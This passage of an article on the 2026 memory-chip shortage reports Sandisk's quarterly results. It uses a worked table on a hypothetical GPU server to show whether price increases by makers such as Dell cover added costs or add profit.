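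The results that the flash memory manufacturer Sandisk announced in May 2026 show how profitable the shortage became for suppliers. Quarterly revenue was $5.95 billion, almost twice that of the quarter before, and net income was $3.6 billion. Sandisk attributed the growth to higher prices and to selling more to data centres. It kept about $61 of every $100 in sales as net income, compared with about $10 at Dell and about $13 at HPE in their October quarters.

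### One customer's increase

Company-wide totals are far too broad to show whether a particular price increase covers costs or adds profit. Suppose a GPU server originally sold for $100 and cost the maker $95, for an expected profit of $5. The table shows the maker's profit after it raises the price by 25% or 45%, for different increases in its costs.

| Price increase | Profit if costs rose 20% | Profit if costs rose 30% | Profit if costs rose 45% |
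|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $11.00 | $1.50 | −$12.75 |
| 45% | $31.00 | $21.50 | $7.25 |

A 25% price increase could leave the maker with more or less profit than it had planned, depending on how much its costs rose. A 45% increase would at least quadruple its profit if costs rose by 30% or less, but would only roughly cover the added costs if they rose by 45%. Costs could plausibly have risen that much for an order with many memory-heavy CPU nodes, but probably not for one made up almost entirely of GPU servers.

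Dell's accounts would look nearly the same whether the increases covered costs or added profit. Even if the full $70 million it sought from XTX were profit, the infrastructure division's operating margin would rise by only 0.17 percentage points for one quarter.
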